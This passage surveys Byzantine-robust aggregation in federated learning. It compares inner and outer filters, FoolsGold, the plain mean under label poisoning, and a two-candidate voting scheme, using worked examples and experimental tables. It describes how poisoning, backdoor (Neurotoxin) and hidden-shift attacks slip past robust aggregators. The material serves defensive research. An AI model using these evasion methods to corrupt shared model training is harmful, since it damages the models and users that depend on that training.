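The median has the largest absolute error in the table, but its ratio is small because the honest updates are far apart in that case. The average makes its largest error when the honest updates are close together, and that error has no limit. If the client that sent 84 sends 84 million instead, the average's ratio in the outward case becomes very large, while the median's ratio stays below 0.5 in both cases.

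A server that chooses a robust rule therefore accepts a limited extra error under hidden attacks in return for protection against an unlimited error. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often hidden attacks occur and how much damage the limited error does over many rounds. Yi and colleagues doubt that the error is always harmless. When clients hold different data, the guarantees for training depend heavily on a smooth loss function, which the deep networks used in practice may not have.

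"Optimal" also usually means optimal up to a constant factor. Minimum-diameter averaging averages the group of n − f updates whose two most distant members are closest together. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that its λ is at most 2f/(n − f), which is within a factor of two of the lower bound. Finding that group can take a very long time when there are many clients. A faster approximation by Yi and colleagues guarantees a λ of at most about 3.8f/(n − f). For κ, another rule by Yi and colleagues has the same guarantee as the trimmed mean, which is about seven times the lower bound when f is a tenth of n.

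When attackers are rare, κ for Krum and the two medians is not within a constant factor of the lower bound. Suppose 50 honest clients send −1, 50 send 1, and a single attacker also sends 1. The honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1. All three rules return 1, while the average of the 101 updates is off by only about 0.01. So κ is at least 1 for the three rules with 101 clients, while the lower bound for f = 1 is about 0.01. Allouah and colleagues used this kind of even split to prove that κ is at least 1/3 for these rules, however small the share of attackers.

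### Measuring a rule against the best possible guess

Another way to score a rule is to compare its error with the smallest worst-case error that the ambiguity allows. *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* (Cambus and Melnyk, 2023) does this for computers, some of them Byzantine, that have to agree on an average without a central server. Any group of n − f updates could be the honest one, so the paper takes the mean of every such group and finds the smallest ball that contains all these means. The centre of the ball is the output with the smallest worst-case error, and the radius is that error. A rule's score is its own error divided by the radius. An input with a real outlier produces a large ball, so the score does not penalise a rule for failing where every rule would fail.

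In the running example, the possible honest means are 4, 22.5, 24.25, 24.5 and 24.75. The ball spans 4 to 24.75, so its centre is the midpoint in the table and its radius is 10.375. By this measure the average is better than the median, because its largest error, 16, is 1.5 times the radius, while the median's, 21.75, is 2.1 times.

But always returning the centre would be a poor defence. If the attacker sends 84 million, the centre moves to about 10.5 million. Cambus and Melnyk point out that attackers can move the centre like this even when all honest clients send the same vector, so they can lead the others to almost any result.

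No rule can guarantee a score below 2 if it must return the honest clients' common value whenever they all agree, which is the obvious requirement to impose as a remedy. When seven clients send 0 and three send 1, such a rule must return 0, because the 0s might be all the honest updates. The possible honest means range from 0 to 3/7, so the radius is 3/14. In the hidden case, where the honest mean is 3/7, the rule is off by 3/7, or twice the radius.

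*Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) proves that minimum-diameter averaging achieves this score in the setting with a server. The rule returns the mean of some group of n − f updates, so its output is one of the possible honest means and lies in the ball. The actual honest mean also lies in the ball, so the two are at most twice the radius apart.

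Stricter requirements on the output weaken the guarantee. If the output must stay within the range of the honest values in every coordinate, the best score the paper proves is $2\sqrt{\min(n,d)}$, where d is the number of coordinates. If it must lie in the convex hull of the honest updates, no rule can guarantee a score better than 2d. The convex-hull requirement is also impractical for almost any real model, because tolerating f attackers takes more than (d + 1)f clients. A model with a million parameters would need over a million clients to tolerate one attacker.

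A good score on this measure does not guarantee good training. Cambus and colleagues report that rules which approximate the honest mean well by this measure did not give good results in their experiments, because Byzantine outliers could still do harm. This fits the example of the centre, which has the best possible score but no protection against a distant attacker.

### What would break the tie

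All these limits apply to a server that has one round of updates and no other information. Three kinds of extra information can help it distinguish the two cases.

One way to tell the two attacks apart would be to know the spread of the honest updates. In the 11-number example, their standard deviation is 3.9 in the hidden case and 0.73 in the outward case. A server that knew the true figure was about 1 could rule out the hidden case and ignore the outer values. But most guarantees and filters use only an upper bound on the spread. An upper bound of 1 rules out the hidden case, but an upper bound of 5 is consistent with both. To recognise a hidden attack, the server would also need a lower bound, so that it could tell when a cluster is too tight to contain only honest updates. A lower bound is hard to obtain because the spread changes during training and the server would have to estimate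 it from updates it cannot trust.

Averaging each client's gradients over many rounds can also help expose hidden attackers. Suppose the honest spread in the hidden case comes only from batch noise, which is independent from round to round, and the true gradient stays the same for 100 rounds. Each honest client's average over those rounds then has a standard deviation of about 0.39. Attackers who send 1 every time are 1.57 away from the honest mean of −4/7, about four standard deviations, so they no longer blend in. Momentum does some of this averaging automatically.

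Like momentum, a longer record does not remove differences between clients' data. Even after 100 rounds, an honest client whose data always produce an update near −7 will look just like an attacker that sends −7 every time. In federated systems with a large population of clients, the server may also sample each one too rarely to build up a record.

The third source of information is fresh data, meaning examples that the clients did not use to compute their updates. In the 11-number example, the two candidate answers have opposite signs, so they would move the model in opposite directions. If the steps are small, the step based on the true honest mean lowers the honest clients' average loss, and the other raises it. Measuring the loss of both resulting models on fresh data can therefore distinguish two cases that are indistinguishable from the updates alone. In Yi and colleagues' method, each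 client draws a new batch of its own data and votes for the model with the lower loss. Small batches make the comparison noisy, and honest clients with different data may vote for different models.

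## How a filter for one attack makes the other worse

A filter built for the wrong kind of attack misses the attackers and discards honest updates instead, so the attackers account for a larger share of the updates that remain.

### What happens to the attackers' share

Suppose 14 of 35 clients are hidden attackers who send nearly identical updates close to the honest mean. The server runs an inner filter, which averages the tightest group of n − f = 35 − 14 = 21 updates. All 14 attackers fall inside this group, so the filter discards the 14 outermost honest updates and keeps only the other seven. The attackers' share of the average rises from 40% (14/35) to 67% (14/21).

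An outer filter instead discards the tightest group of f updates and averages the rest, so it would remove all 14 of these attackers. But if the attackers send long vectors in scattered directions, the tightest 14 updates are all honest. The filter discards them, and the attackers again make up 14 of the remaining 21.

The table gives the share of malicious updates in the final average.

| 14 attackers among 35 clients | Plain mean | Inner filter | Outer filter |
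|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, nearly identical | 40% | 67% | 0% |
| Outward, scattered | 40% | 0% | 67% |
| Outward, nearly identical | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows that an outer filter can also stop outward attackers if they all send the same vector, because the filter detects tight groups wherever they are.

Attackers with the same share of the updates can do very different amounts of damage. If hidden attackers' updates are 1 unit from the honest mean, they shift a plain average by 0.4 and the inner filter's output by 0.67, provided the seven remaining honest updates still average to the honest mean. If outward attackers' updates average 1,000 units from the honest mean, they shift a plain average by 400 and the outer filter's output by up to 667. A server that can run only one filter therefore has good reason to choose the inner one, and most published rules resemble it.

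The wrong filter does little harm when there are few attackers. If all b attackers among n clients survive a filter that removes f updates, their share of the updates rises from b/n to b/(n − f). With three attackers among 35 clients and f = 3, the share rises from 8.6% to 9.4%. When f = b and more than a third of all clients are attackers, they send most of the surviving updates. A second robust rule can't then repair the result, because most of its inputs are malicious.

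*Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2024) measures how many malicious updates get through the filter. The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. The five malicious clients used the A Little Is Enough attack, which shifts every coordinate by z standard deviations. Their version of MultiKrum averaged 18 of the 25 updates.

| Shift z | Attackers that MultiKrum keeps | Accuracy |
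|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 55.8% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 45.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 45.3% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 87.4% |

Accuracy without an attack was 88.5%. In the first three rows, all seven discarded updates were honest, so the attackers' share of the updates rose from 20% to 28%. The sudden change between z = 1 and z = 1.5 is consistent with the geometry of independent noise in many dimensions, where five identical updates score better than honest ones until z reaches about 1.25.

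Keeping malicious values out of the result is not enough either. In the same experiments, the coordinate-wise median never returned a malicious value when z was 1 or more, yet accuracy was only 47–49%. The malicious values were all on one side, so the median was an honest value from that side.

### Two defences that treat similarity in opposite ways

Krum gives the best scores to updates that lie close to others. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) proposed FoolsGold, a defence that gives such updates less weight. It targets sybils, false identities that one attacker uses to join the system many times. Sybils share a goal, so their updates should point in more similar directions than those of honest clients with different data.

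Their first experiment shows how few malicious clients the attack needs. Ten honest clients each held the MNIST images of one digit, and the attacker's clients held 1s labelled as 7s. With one malicious client, the model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, the figure rose to 96.2%, because they outnumbered the only honest client that held 1s.

FoolsGold sets a weight for each client in four steps:

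1. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far and finds the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. The full method looks mainly at the parameters that matter most for the model's predictions.
2. If an honest client happens to resemble a sybil, the server reduces that similarity. Suppose the two have a similarity of 0.5, which is the honest client's highest, while the sybil's highest is 0.95 with another sybil. The server multiplies 0.5 by 0.5/0.95 and gets 0.26.
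3. Each client's weight is 1 minus its highest remaining similarity. The server then scales the weights so that the largest is 1.
4. A steep function pushes the weights towards the extremes. With the standard setting, anything below about 0.38 becomes 0 and anything above about 0.62 becomes 1.

Two sybils with a similarity of 0.95 would start with weights of 0.05 and end with 0. More sybils make detection easier. FoolsGold stopped the attack even with 990 sybils and only ten honest clients, far beyond the limit of one half that applies to Krum or the median. FoolsGold relies on the attackers' updates resembling one another, whereas that limit applies whatever updates they send.

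MultiKrum did badly in the same tests, although Fung and colleagues gave it the exact number of sybils. The honest clients each had data for one digit, so their updates were very different, while the sybils' updates were alike. As a result, MultiKrum removed honest clients. It failed completely once sybils exceeded a third of all clients.

FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because it detects attackers by how closely their updates resemble each other. It compares only the directions of updates, so multiplying an update by a thousand does not change its weight. A lone outward attacker could therefore keep full weight and move the model as far as it liked. Fung and colleagues left such attacks out of their threat model, arguing that other defences detect unusually long updates.

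Attackers can also make an honest client look like a sybil by copying its updates, as in the mimic attack. FoolsGold would then remove the honest client along with its copies. If that client were the only one with images of a certain digit, the model would not learn that digit. Fung and colleagues observed a milder error of this kind on network-traffic data, where FoolsGold penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with an attacker.

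"Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning" recommends pairing FoolsGold with a defence against a limited number of attackers, and evaluates it with MultiKrum. Each defence constrains attackers who try to evade the other. Two sybils with the same update can hide their similarity from FoolsGold if one adds a noise vector and the other subtracts it, which leaves the sum of their updates unchanged. If the noise is perpendicular to the harmful direction and equal in length to the original update, their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0. But the updates are then farther apart, so they lose the advantage that near-identical updates have under Krum.

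FoolsGold and MultiKrum together can still miss attackers whose updates are about as far apart as honest ones. MultiKrum also removes f clients even if FoolsGold has already dealt with every sybil. When each honest client holds a different digit, setting f = 1 can keep the model from learning one digit in a round with no attack.

### When the plain mean has the better guarantee

A filter that discards honest clients is useful only if it prevents more damage than it causes. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a case in which many filters do not. In label poisoning, some clients have wrong labels in their data but otherwise follow the protocol. For example, users of an email service might mark spam as legitimate to corrupt its spam detector.

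Two of their assumptions are standard: the loss has a lower bound, and its gradient changes smoothly. The other three limit how far updates can stray, with δ = b/n as the share of poisoned clients:

- Each honest client's gradient lies within a distance ξ of the honest mean gradient.
- Batch noise has a variance of at most σ² for every client, poisoned or not.
- Each poisoned client's gradient lies within a distance A of the honest mean gradient.

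They describe a robust rule by a coefficient ρ, which limits its error to ρ times the distance from the honest mean to the farthest honest update. No rule can have a ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ), or below 1 once that fraction exceeds 1. The theorems then bound the average squared gradient over many rounds of training with momentum. The parts that do not shrink with more rounds are

$$O(\rho^2 \xi^2)\ \text{for a robust rule}, \qquad O(\delta^2 A^2)\ \text{for the plain mean},$$

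with the same constants in both. The mean therefore has the better bound whenever δA is less than ρξ. If one client in ten has poisoned labels, even the best conceivable ρ is 0.125, so the mean has the better bound as long as A is less than 1.25ξ.

A third theorem gives a lower bound of order δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ². Its proof uses two situations in which the server receives the same information but different clients are honest. The mean matches this lower bound up to a constant when A is at most on the order of ξ.

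The table shows Peng and colleagues' formulas for the case A = ξ, without constants. The FABA rule removes updates far from the mean.

| Rule | Order of squared error | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | δ²ξ² | 0.01ξ² | 0.09ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016ξ² | 0.56ξ² |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.1ξ² | 0.3ξ² |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.02ξ² | 9ξ² |

These are upper bounds, so they prove that the mean has the better guarantee, but not that it always has the smaller error.

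The case A = ξ is realistic for label poisoning because a wrong label can change a gradient only by a limited amount. In softmax regression, a simple classifier, the gradient for an image is its pixel values multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. A false label changes that difference, which lies between −1 and 1 for each class, but not the pixel values. When each honest client holds a single class, honest gradients differ widely, so ξ is large. With nine honest clients, ten classes and images of similar brightness, the proven bounds limit A to about eight times ξ. In the experiments, A and ξ were close.

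Peng and colleagues then trained a small network on MNIST with ten clients. One client was poisoned and changed each label d to 9 − d with a given probability. A parameter β controlled how unevenly the clients shared the digits, and a smaller β made the split more uneven. They also tested LFighter, a defence designed against label flipping, which groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser groups. In this respect it resembles an outer filter.

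| β | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 94.0% | 75.1% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |

In the last row, where there is no attack, the trimmed mean scores 14 points below the plain mean. Flipping every label at one client lowers its score by another 7.5 points, so the filter does more harm here than the attack.

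The mean loses in some settings. At β = 0.1 with every label flipped, FABA and LFighter beat it by 11 points, and LFighter kept that lead at β = 0.03. The mean came first at every flipping rate only for β = 0.01. It was clearly the worst in softmax regression with the same data at every client. Peng and colleagues recommend it when clients' data differ greatly or when the poisoned gradients deviate no more than honest ones do.

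In the most uneven setting Peng and colleagues tested, each of the ten clients held images of a different digit, so only the poisoned client had images of its digit. No rule could have learned that digit properly, and every method did worse than training without an attack. The mean still did best with one poisoned client, and generally with two or three. Peng and colleagues note that Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and two co-authors reported in 2022 that the mean withstood poisoning in production systems, but with less than 0.1% of clients poisoned.

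None of this protects the mean from a client that can send any vector. Such a client can make A arbitrarily large, and the mean's bound grows with A², while a robust rule's bound does not depend on A. The result therefore applies to systems where attackers can corrupt data but not the software that computes the updates. An operator who cannot rule out altered software still needs protection against outward attacks.

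### Choosing f without knowing the kind of attack

The server's choice of f determines how many honest clients a filter risks discarding. By Chen and colleagues' lower bound, a rule's κ is at least f/(n − b − f) when f is at least b. With 35 clients, three of them Byzantine, the two settings compare as follows:

$$f = 3:\ \frac{3}{35-3-3} \approx 0.10, \qquad f = 14:\ \frac{14}{35-3-14} \approx 0.78.$$

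Preparing for 14 attackers when there are only three multiplies the lowest possible κ by 7.5, and so the guaranteed error by about 2.7.

A simple example shows where the error comes from. Suppose 21 clients send 0 and 14 send 1. A rule that tolerates 14 attackers must return 0. If the only attackers are three of the clients that sent 0, the honest clients sent 18 zeros and 14 ones. Their mean is 0.44, so the rule is off by 0.44, while the plain average, 0.40, is off by only 0.04.

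Chen and colleagues also showed that Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of the lower bound. This proves how the error grows with f but leaves its actual size largely uncertain. For f = 14, the guaranteed κ could be anywhere from 0.78 to 65.

Overestimating f does harm even when every client is honest. Chen and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, list the trimmed mean's κ in that case as f/(n − f), which is 0.09 for f = 3 and 0.67 for f = 14. The coordinate-wise median behaves like a trimmed mean with f at its maximum. Its κ is 0.94, and an operator cannot lower it because the median has no f to set.

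Underestimating f can be far worse. Chen and colleagues give the example of the trimmed mean, which with f = 3 would drop only three of 14 huge values. They do not prove that every rule fails this way, and the median would withstand all 14.

They conclude that the best setting is f = b. This is correct for a guarantee against every attack, because outward attackers can do unlimited damage when f is too small. Against 14 hidden attackers, though, an inner filter does better with a smaller f. The attackers' share of the average is 67% with f = 14, 44% with f = 3 and 40% with no filter. An operator who knows b exactly therefore still needs to know the kind of attack to choose the least harmful f.

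### Attackers who use both kinds at once

Attackers can also mix the two kinds of attack. Suppose ten of the 14 attackers send the same hidden update and the other four send huge vectors in scattered directions. An inner filter discards the four huge vectors and ten honest updates, which leaves ten hidden attackers among 21 updates, or 48%. An outer filter discards the ten hidden attackers and the four honest updates nearest to them. The four huge vectors then make up 19% of the average, and the damage they can do has no limit. Against the inner filter, this mix is weaker than 14 hidden attackers, but it contaminates both filters' outputs in the same round.

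*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how one filtering error can lead to others over several rounds. The filter repeatedly accepts hidden updates, which corrupt the shared model. Honest clients then train from the corrupted model, so the distances of their next updates become abnormally large. This makes it easier for malicious updates designed for Krum to pass as normal, and training eventually collapses.

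Jiang and colleagues tested defences against seven simultaneous attacks, including label flipping, a backdoor, sign flipping and random parameters. In a small version on MNIST, eight clients trained for ten rounds, and seven of them each used a different attack. Bulyan filters whole updates and then single coordinates, and with seven attackers their version selects one update per round. It selected the client using A Little Is Enough nine times and a client using an attack on Krum once, but never the honest client. It rejected the other five attacks, which were more conspicuous, in every round, and accuracy was 9.5%, no better than guessing.

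This fits the first step of the cascade, but the later steps have not been tested directly. The experiment did not compare the mixture with each attack alone, and seven attackers among eight clients is far more than Bulyan can tolerate. It also simplified the hidden attack, using random noise instead of the original's coordinated shift.

Jiang and colleagues' defence, FedGuard, accepted no attackers in that test and reached 84.8% accuracy. The server gives every client a small set of clean examples to train on, about seven images for MNIST, repeated many times. An honestly trained model should be very confident about these images, and most attacks reduce that confidence. The server trains a classifier on simulated honest and malicious models and uses it to judge the clients' models. With 27 of 30 clients attacking and MNIST data divided evenly, FedGuard reached 96.2%, compared with 75.7%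 for the median and 98.6% for ordinary averaging without an attack.

The classifier learns from simulations of known attacks, so its performance against a new one is less certain. An attacker also receives the clean examples and could try to produce a harmful model that still makes confident predictions on them.

### The hybrid sparse attack

Özfatura and colleagues' hybrid sparse attack shifts most coordinates of an update by a small amount, $z_1$ standard deviations, and a selected few by a larger amount, $z_2$ = 1.5. The small shifts should pass tests of individual coordinates, and the larger ones add little to the total distance that Krum measures. Neither kind of shift is outward in Yi and colleagues' sense, because a value 1.5 standard deviations from the mean is ordinary in any one coordinate.

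With 25 clients, five of them malicious, the A Little Is Enough formula gives $z_1$ ≈ 0.25. Suppose the attackers apply the larger shift to 0.5% of the coordinates and every coordinate is equally noisy. The size of the whole shift, relative to a typical honest client's distance from the mean, becomes

$$\sqrt{0.995 \times 0.25^2 + 0.005 \times 1.5^2} \approx 0.27.$$

The total distance rises by less than a tenth, while the push in the selected coordinates is six times as strong.

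The attackers choose those coordinates with an algorithm from network pruning, which deletes connections that a model can do without. They attack the connections that the algorithm would keep, but limit how many are in the last layer, where large changes are easier to detect.

The table compares the hybrid attack with A Little Is Enough on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, these rules reached between 80% and 89%.

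| Rule | A Little Is Enough, same data | Hybrid, same data | A Little Is Enough, uneven data | Hybrid, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 55.8% | 16.3% | 49.7% | 9.8% |
| Bulyan | 47.1% | 31.3% | 34.7% | 9.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8% | 39.5% | 42.1% | 10.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 45.1% | 35.7% | 34.5% | 22.9% |
| Geometric median | 48.7% | 42.7% | 32.9% | 10.0% |
| Centred clipping | 80.7% | 33.9% | 59.7% | 17.6% |

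Several older attacks did little damage against at least one defence. On uneven data, MultiKrum kept 87% accuracy under both Min-Max and relocated orthogonal perturbation, which attacks centred clipping's reference point. Under the hybrid attack, the best of eight defences reached 22.9%, so switching to another of them would not have solved the problem.

Part of the gap in the table comes from the weak setting used for A Little Is Enough. With a shift of one standard deviation, that attack brought MultiKrum down to 45% instead of 56%, which is still much higher than the hybrid attack's 16%. The main experiments assume that attackers can predict the honest updates, but Özfatura and colleagues report that attackers who used only their own data did at least as well overall.

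### Combining filters into one output

Since different rules stop different attacks, a server might run several and merge the results. Yue, Jin and colleagues tested this idea with 30 clients on three datasets in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024). In their method, Hybrid-NR, the server applies several rules to the same updates, then applies a final rule to their outputs. The final rule is usually FreqFed, which compares the slowly varying parts of its inputs, groups them by direction and averages the largest group.

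In another experiment, one team of attackers used Neurotoxin, a backdoor attack that hides its changes in coordinates that honest clients barely alter, while a second team used inner-product manipulation. FreqFed on its own withstood each attack separately but not both together, because its grouping step broke down. Mixing attacks does not always help the attackers. A defence called Balance lost more than 40 points of accuracy to Neurotoxin alone, but lost less when half of the attackers switched to a different attack.

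Hybrid-NR avoided the worst failures of the single rules. On average across attacks, it lost less than ten points of accuracy, even when 30% to 50% of clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, it took 1.57 seconds, compared with 0.25 to 0.41 seconds for three of the single defences. But Yue and colleagues also designed an attack, Trapsetter, that did 5–15% more damage than existing ones and remained effective against hybrid defences.

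Any combination of aggregation rules takes n updates and returns one vector, so it is also an aggregation rule. Like any other, it is not guaranteed to beat the plain average against both kinds of attack. Running the rules in a different order, weighting them or choosing among them at random does not change this.

The earlier example of 11 numbers shows what happens in practice. The honest mean is −4/7 in the hidden case and 4/7 in the outward case, and with f = 5 the inner filter returns 5/6 and the outer filter −5/6. Three ways of combining rules give these results:

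| Combination | Output | Error if hidden | Error if outward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two filters' outputs | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Average of the updates that both filters keep | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Majority of median, trimmed mean, Krum and the outer filter | 1 | 1.57 | 0.43 |

The first two combinations return exactly the plain average. The third has the bias that most of its members share. Averaging the two outputs also brings back the mean's weakness, because scattered outward attackers can move the outer filter's output without limit, and that output makes up half of the result.

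Keeping only the updates that pass both filters can remove every attacker, but it also discards most of the honest updates. Among 35 clients with f = 14, the inner filter removes the outermost 14 updates and the outer filter removes the tightest 14. Whether the attackers are hidden or outward, one of the filters removes all of them, and seven honest updates remain. Those seven come from a ring between the core and the edge, so their average need not be close to the honest mean. Even if it is, it has 1.7 times as much random error as the average of all 21 honest updates. In the 11-number example, only the value 0 passes both filters. Attackers can also evade both filters by adding enough noise to their updates to look neither tight nor distant. Yue and colleagues did not test intersections because robust rules often differ so much that no update passes all of them.

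Some aggregation rules, such as FoolsGold, also use updates from earlier rounds. This helps only if honest clients and attackers behave differently over time, and attackers choose the updates that make up their own history.

Some recent filters use information that attackers do not control. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that honest updates can be scattered while malicious ones form a dense group that a clustering defence accepts. Their server knows that at least two clients are honest. It uses the distance between two of these clients' updates to decide how close together updates should be, and uses the known clients to decide which group to keep. This works to the extent that the known clients are typical of the rest.

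Yue and colleagues' second method, Hybrid-R, instead uses 100 examples held by the server. The server tries each rule's output on the current model and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss on those examples. Hybrid-R was among the most robust defences in their tests, but it sometimes did worse than Hybrid-NR, such as against Min-Max on CIFAR-10. They suspect overfitting, since the server uses the same 100 examples in every round.

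## Two candidate models and a vote

Hybrid-R tests candidate updates on the server's own data, but many federated servers have none. Yi and colleagues leave the test to the clients, who use their own data to vote between two candidate models.

### One round of 2PRASHB

The algorithm's name, 2PRASHB, refers to its two phases and to the "stochastic heavy ball", an older name for training with momentum. A round runs as follows:

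1. The server sends out the current model $\theta_{t-1}$ and collects n momenta, as in training with a single rule.
2. The server runs two filters on the same n momenta. The inner filter returns R and the outer filter returns Q.
3. The server takes a trial step with each, which gives the models $\theta_{t-1} - \gamma R$ and $\theta_{t-1} - \gamma Q$, and sends both to every client.
4. Each honest client draws a new batch of its own data, computes the loss of both models on it, and votes for the model with the lower loss.
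5. The server adopts the model with more votes and breaks ties arbitrarily.

The clients can't each keep the model they prefer, because they would then be training different models. Distributed systems engineers call this a split-brain state.

Step 4 uses a new batch because an honest client judging the candidates on its old batch would tend to favour the one that kept its own update. Attackers also can't tailor their updates to the new batch, because they must commit to them before anyone draws it. *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) relies on the same order of events, with the server scoring each update on a fresh sample.

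Byzantine clients also vote. Their best strategy is to vote for the worse model, since abstaining would only lower the number of votes the better model needs to win.

### How the filters find a tight group

The inner filter keeps the tightest group of n − f updates, and the outer filter discards the tightest group of f. Yi and colleagues measure tightness in two ways. The tightest group is the one that fits in the smallest ball in the 1-center form, and the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to a centre in the 1-mean form.

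Finding the exact answer is NP-hard in both forms, so no known algorithm does it quickly when there are many clients. The filters therefore consider only the received updates as possible centres. The inner filter works like this:

1. For each update, find the n − f updates nearest to it, counting the update itself.
2. Give the update a cost: the distance to the farthest of these neighbours (1-center) or the sum of the squared distances to all of them (1-mean).
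3. Take the update with the lowest cost and return the average of its n − f neighbours.

The 1-mean cost is the same as the score in the later variant of Krum, so the two rules pick the same update. Krum returns that update, while the inner filter returns the average of the update's neighbourhood. In the running example of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 84, Krum returns 3, and the inner filter averages 1, 2, 3 and 10 to get 4, the honest mean.

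The outer filter runs the same search with f neighbours instead of n − f, then averages everything outside the group it selects. It needs f to be at least 2, because with f = 1 each update forms its own group with a score of zero, and the filter discards an arbitrary client.

Most of the computing time goes to finding the distances between all pairs of updates, which takes time of order n²d for n clients and d parameters. With 35 clients there are 595 pairs. The exact search for the group with the smallest diameter may have to consider all of the about 2.3 billion possible groups of 21 clients. The outer filter can reuse the inner filter's distances, so running both takes little more computation than running one.

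### Both filters on the 11 numbers

The 11 updates from the earlier thought experiment were −7, −5, −1, 0, five 1s, 3.5 and 4.5. If four of the 1s are malicious (the hidden case), the honest mean is −4/7. If the four outermost values are malicious (the outward case), it is 4/7. Suppose the server sets f = 4, the true number of attackers.

The inner filter selects seven values that are close together. The 1-center form uses 0 as the centre because six other values lie within 1 of it. The 1-mean form uses 1, where the squared distances add up to 5, compared with 6 around 0. Both forms select the same group, −1, 0 and the five 1s, and return its mean, 4/7.

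The outer filter searches for four close values and finds four 1s, which are zero distance apart. It discards them and averages the other seven values, which gives −4/7.

| | Honest mean | Error of inner filter | Error of outer filter | Error of plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attack | −4/7 | 8/7 | 0 | 4/7 |
| Outward attack | 4/7 | 0 | 8/7 | 4/7 |

In each case one filter is exactly right and the other has twice the error of the plain average. Choosing between them at random would do no better than the plain average, so the scheme helps only to the extent that the vote picks the right filter more often than chance.

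The exact answers also depend on f. With f = 5, as in the earlier calculation, even the right filter is off by 0.26.

### From a factor of two to λ and κ

Restricting the centres to received updates at most doubles the radius. For the 1-center form, suppose the smallest ball covering n − f updates has radius r. Any two of these updates are at most 2r apart, since each is within r of the centre. A ball of radius 2r around any one of them therefore covers them all, so the filter finds a ball of radius at most 2r.

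For the 1-mean form, if we try each member of the best possible group as the centre, the group's sum of squared distances is on average exactly twice the sum around its mean. At least one member therefore gives a sum no more than twice the sum around the mean.

Yi and colleagues turn these facts into guarantees for the inner filter. The filter's group and the honest group S both have n − f members, so they differ in at most f places, and the distance between their averages is at most

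$$\frac{f}{n-f} \times \text{(the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other)}.$$

The groups also share at least one member, because f is less than n/2. Going through that shared member, the distance in brackets is at most the diameter of S plus the diameter of the filter's group. The filter's ball has at most twice the best radius, and the best radius is no larger than that of the ball around S. A classical theorem by Jung limits the radius of that ball to the diameter of S divided by √2. The filter's group therefore has a diameter of at most 2√2 times that of S, and adding the diameter of S itself gives

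$$\lambda \le \frac{(1 + 2\sqrt{2})\,f}{n-f} \approx \frac{3.83f}{n-f}.$$

The 1-center form is therefore within a factor of four of the lower bound f/(n − f).

The 1-mean argument replaces diameters with sums of squares. The filter's group has at most twice the smallest possible sum, and so at most twice the sum of the honest group. Together the two groups contribute three times the honest sum, which leads to

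$$\kappa \le \frac{6f(n-f)}{(n-2f)^2}.$$

This is 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the lower bound f/(n − 2f). The ratio is close to 6 when attackers are rare but grows as f approaches n/2. The table shows the guarantees for 35 clients.

| f | Lowest possible λ | λ, 1-center | λ, 1-mean | Lowest possible κ | κ, 1-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.33 | 2.7 |
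| 14 | 0.67 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2 | 36 |

The theorem and its proof in the appendix establish a near-optimal κ only for the 1-mean form. The 1-center bound on κ has an additional factor that grows with f, although one remark in the paper calls κ near-optimal for the 1-center form too.

An example shows this difference between the forms. Suppose that of 21 honest clients, 19 send 0, one sends 10 and one sends −10, so the honest mean is 0. Of the 14 attackers, one sends 9.8 and the rest send 9.9. A ball around 0 needs a radius of 9.9 to cover 21 updates, but a ball around 9.8 needs only 9.8. The 1-center filter therefore keeps all 14 attackers and returns 7.1. The 1-mean filter counts all the distances, not just the largest, so it picks 0 as its centre, keeps only two attackers and returns 0.9. An error of 7.1 is modest next to the honest diameter of 20, which λ uses, but large next to the honest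 standard deviation of 3.1, which κ uses.

None of these guarantees covers the outer filter. No guarantee with a finite λ or κ could, because scattered outward attackers can move the filter's output arbitrarily far, so only the vote protects the model against them.

### What the losses compare

The vote does not ask which candidate is closer to the honest mean. Let $g_i$ be the gradient on client i's new batch. For small steps,

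$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta - \gamma Q) - \mathcal{L}_i(\theta - \gamma R) \approx \gamma\, g_i \cdot (R - Q).$$

A client thus votes for the inner candidate if its gradient has a positive inner product with R − Q, and for the outer candidate if the product is negative. In the 11-number example, R − Q is 8/7. A client whose gradient on its new batch equals the honest mean correctly votes for the outer candidate in the hidden case and for the inner one in the outward case.

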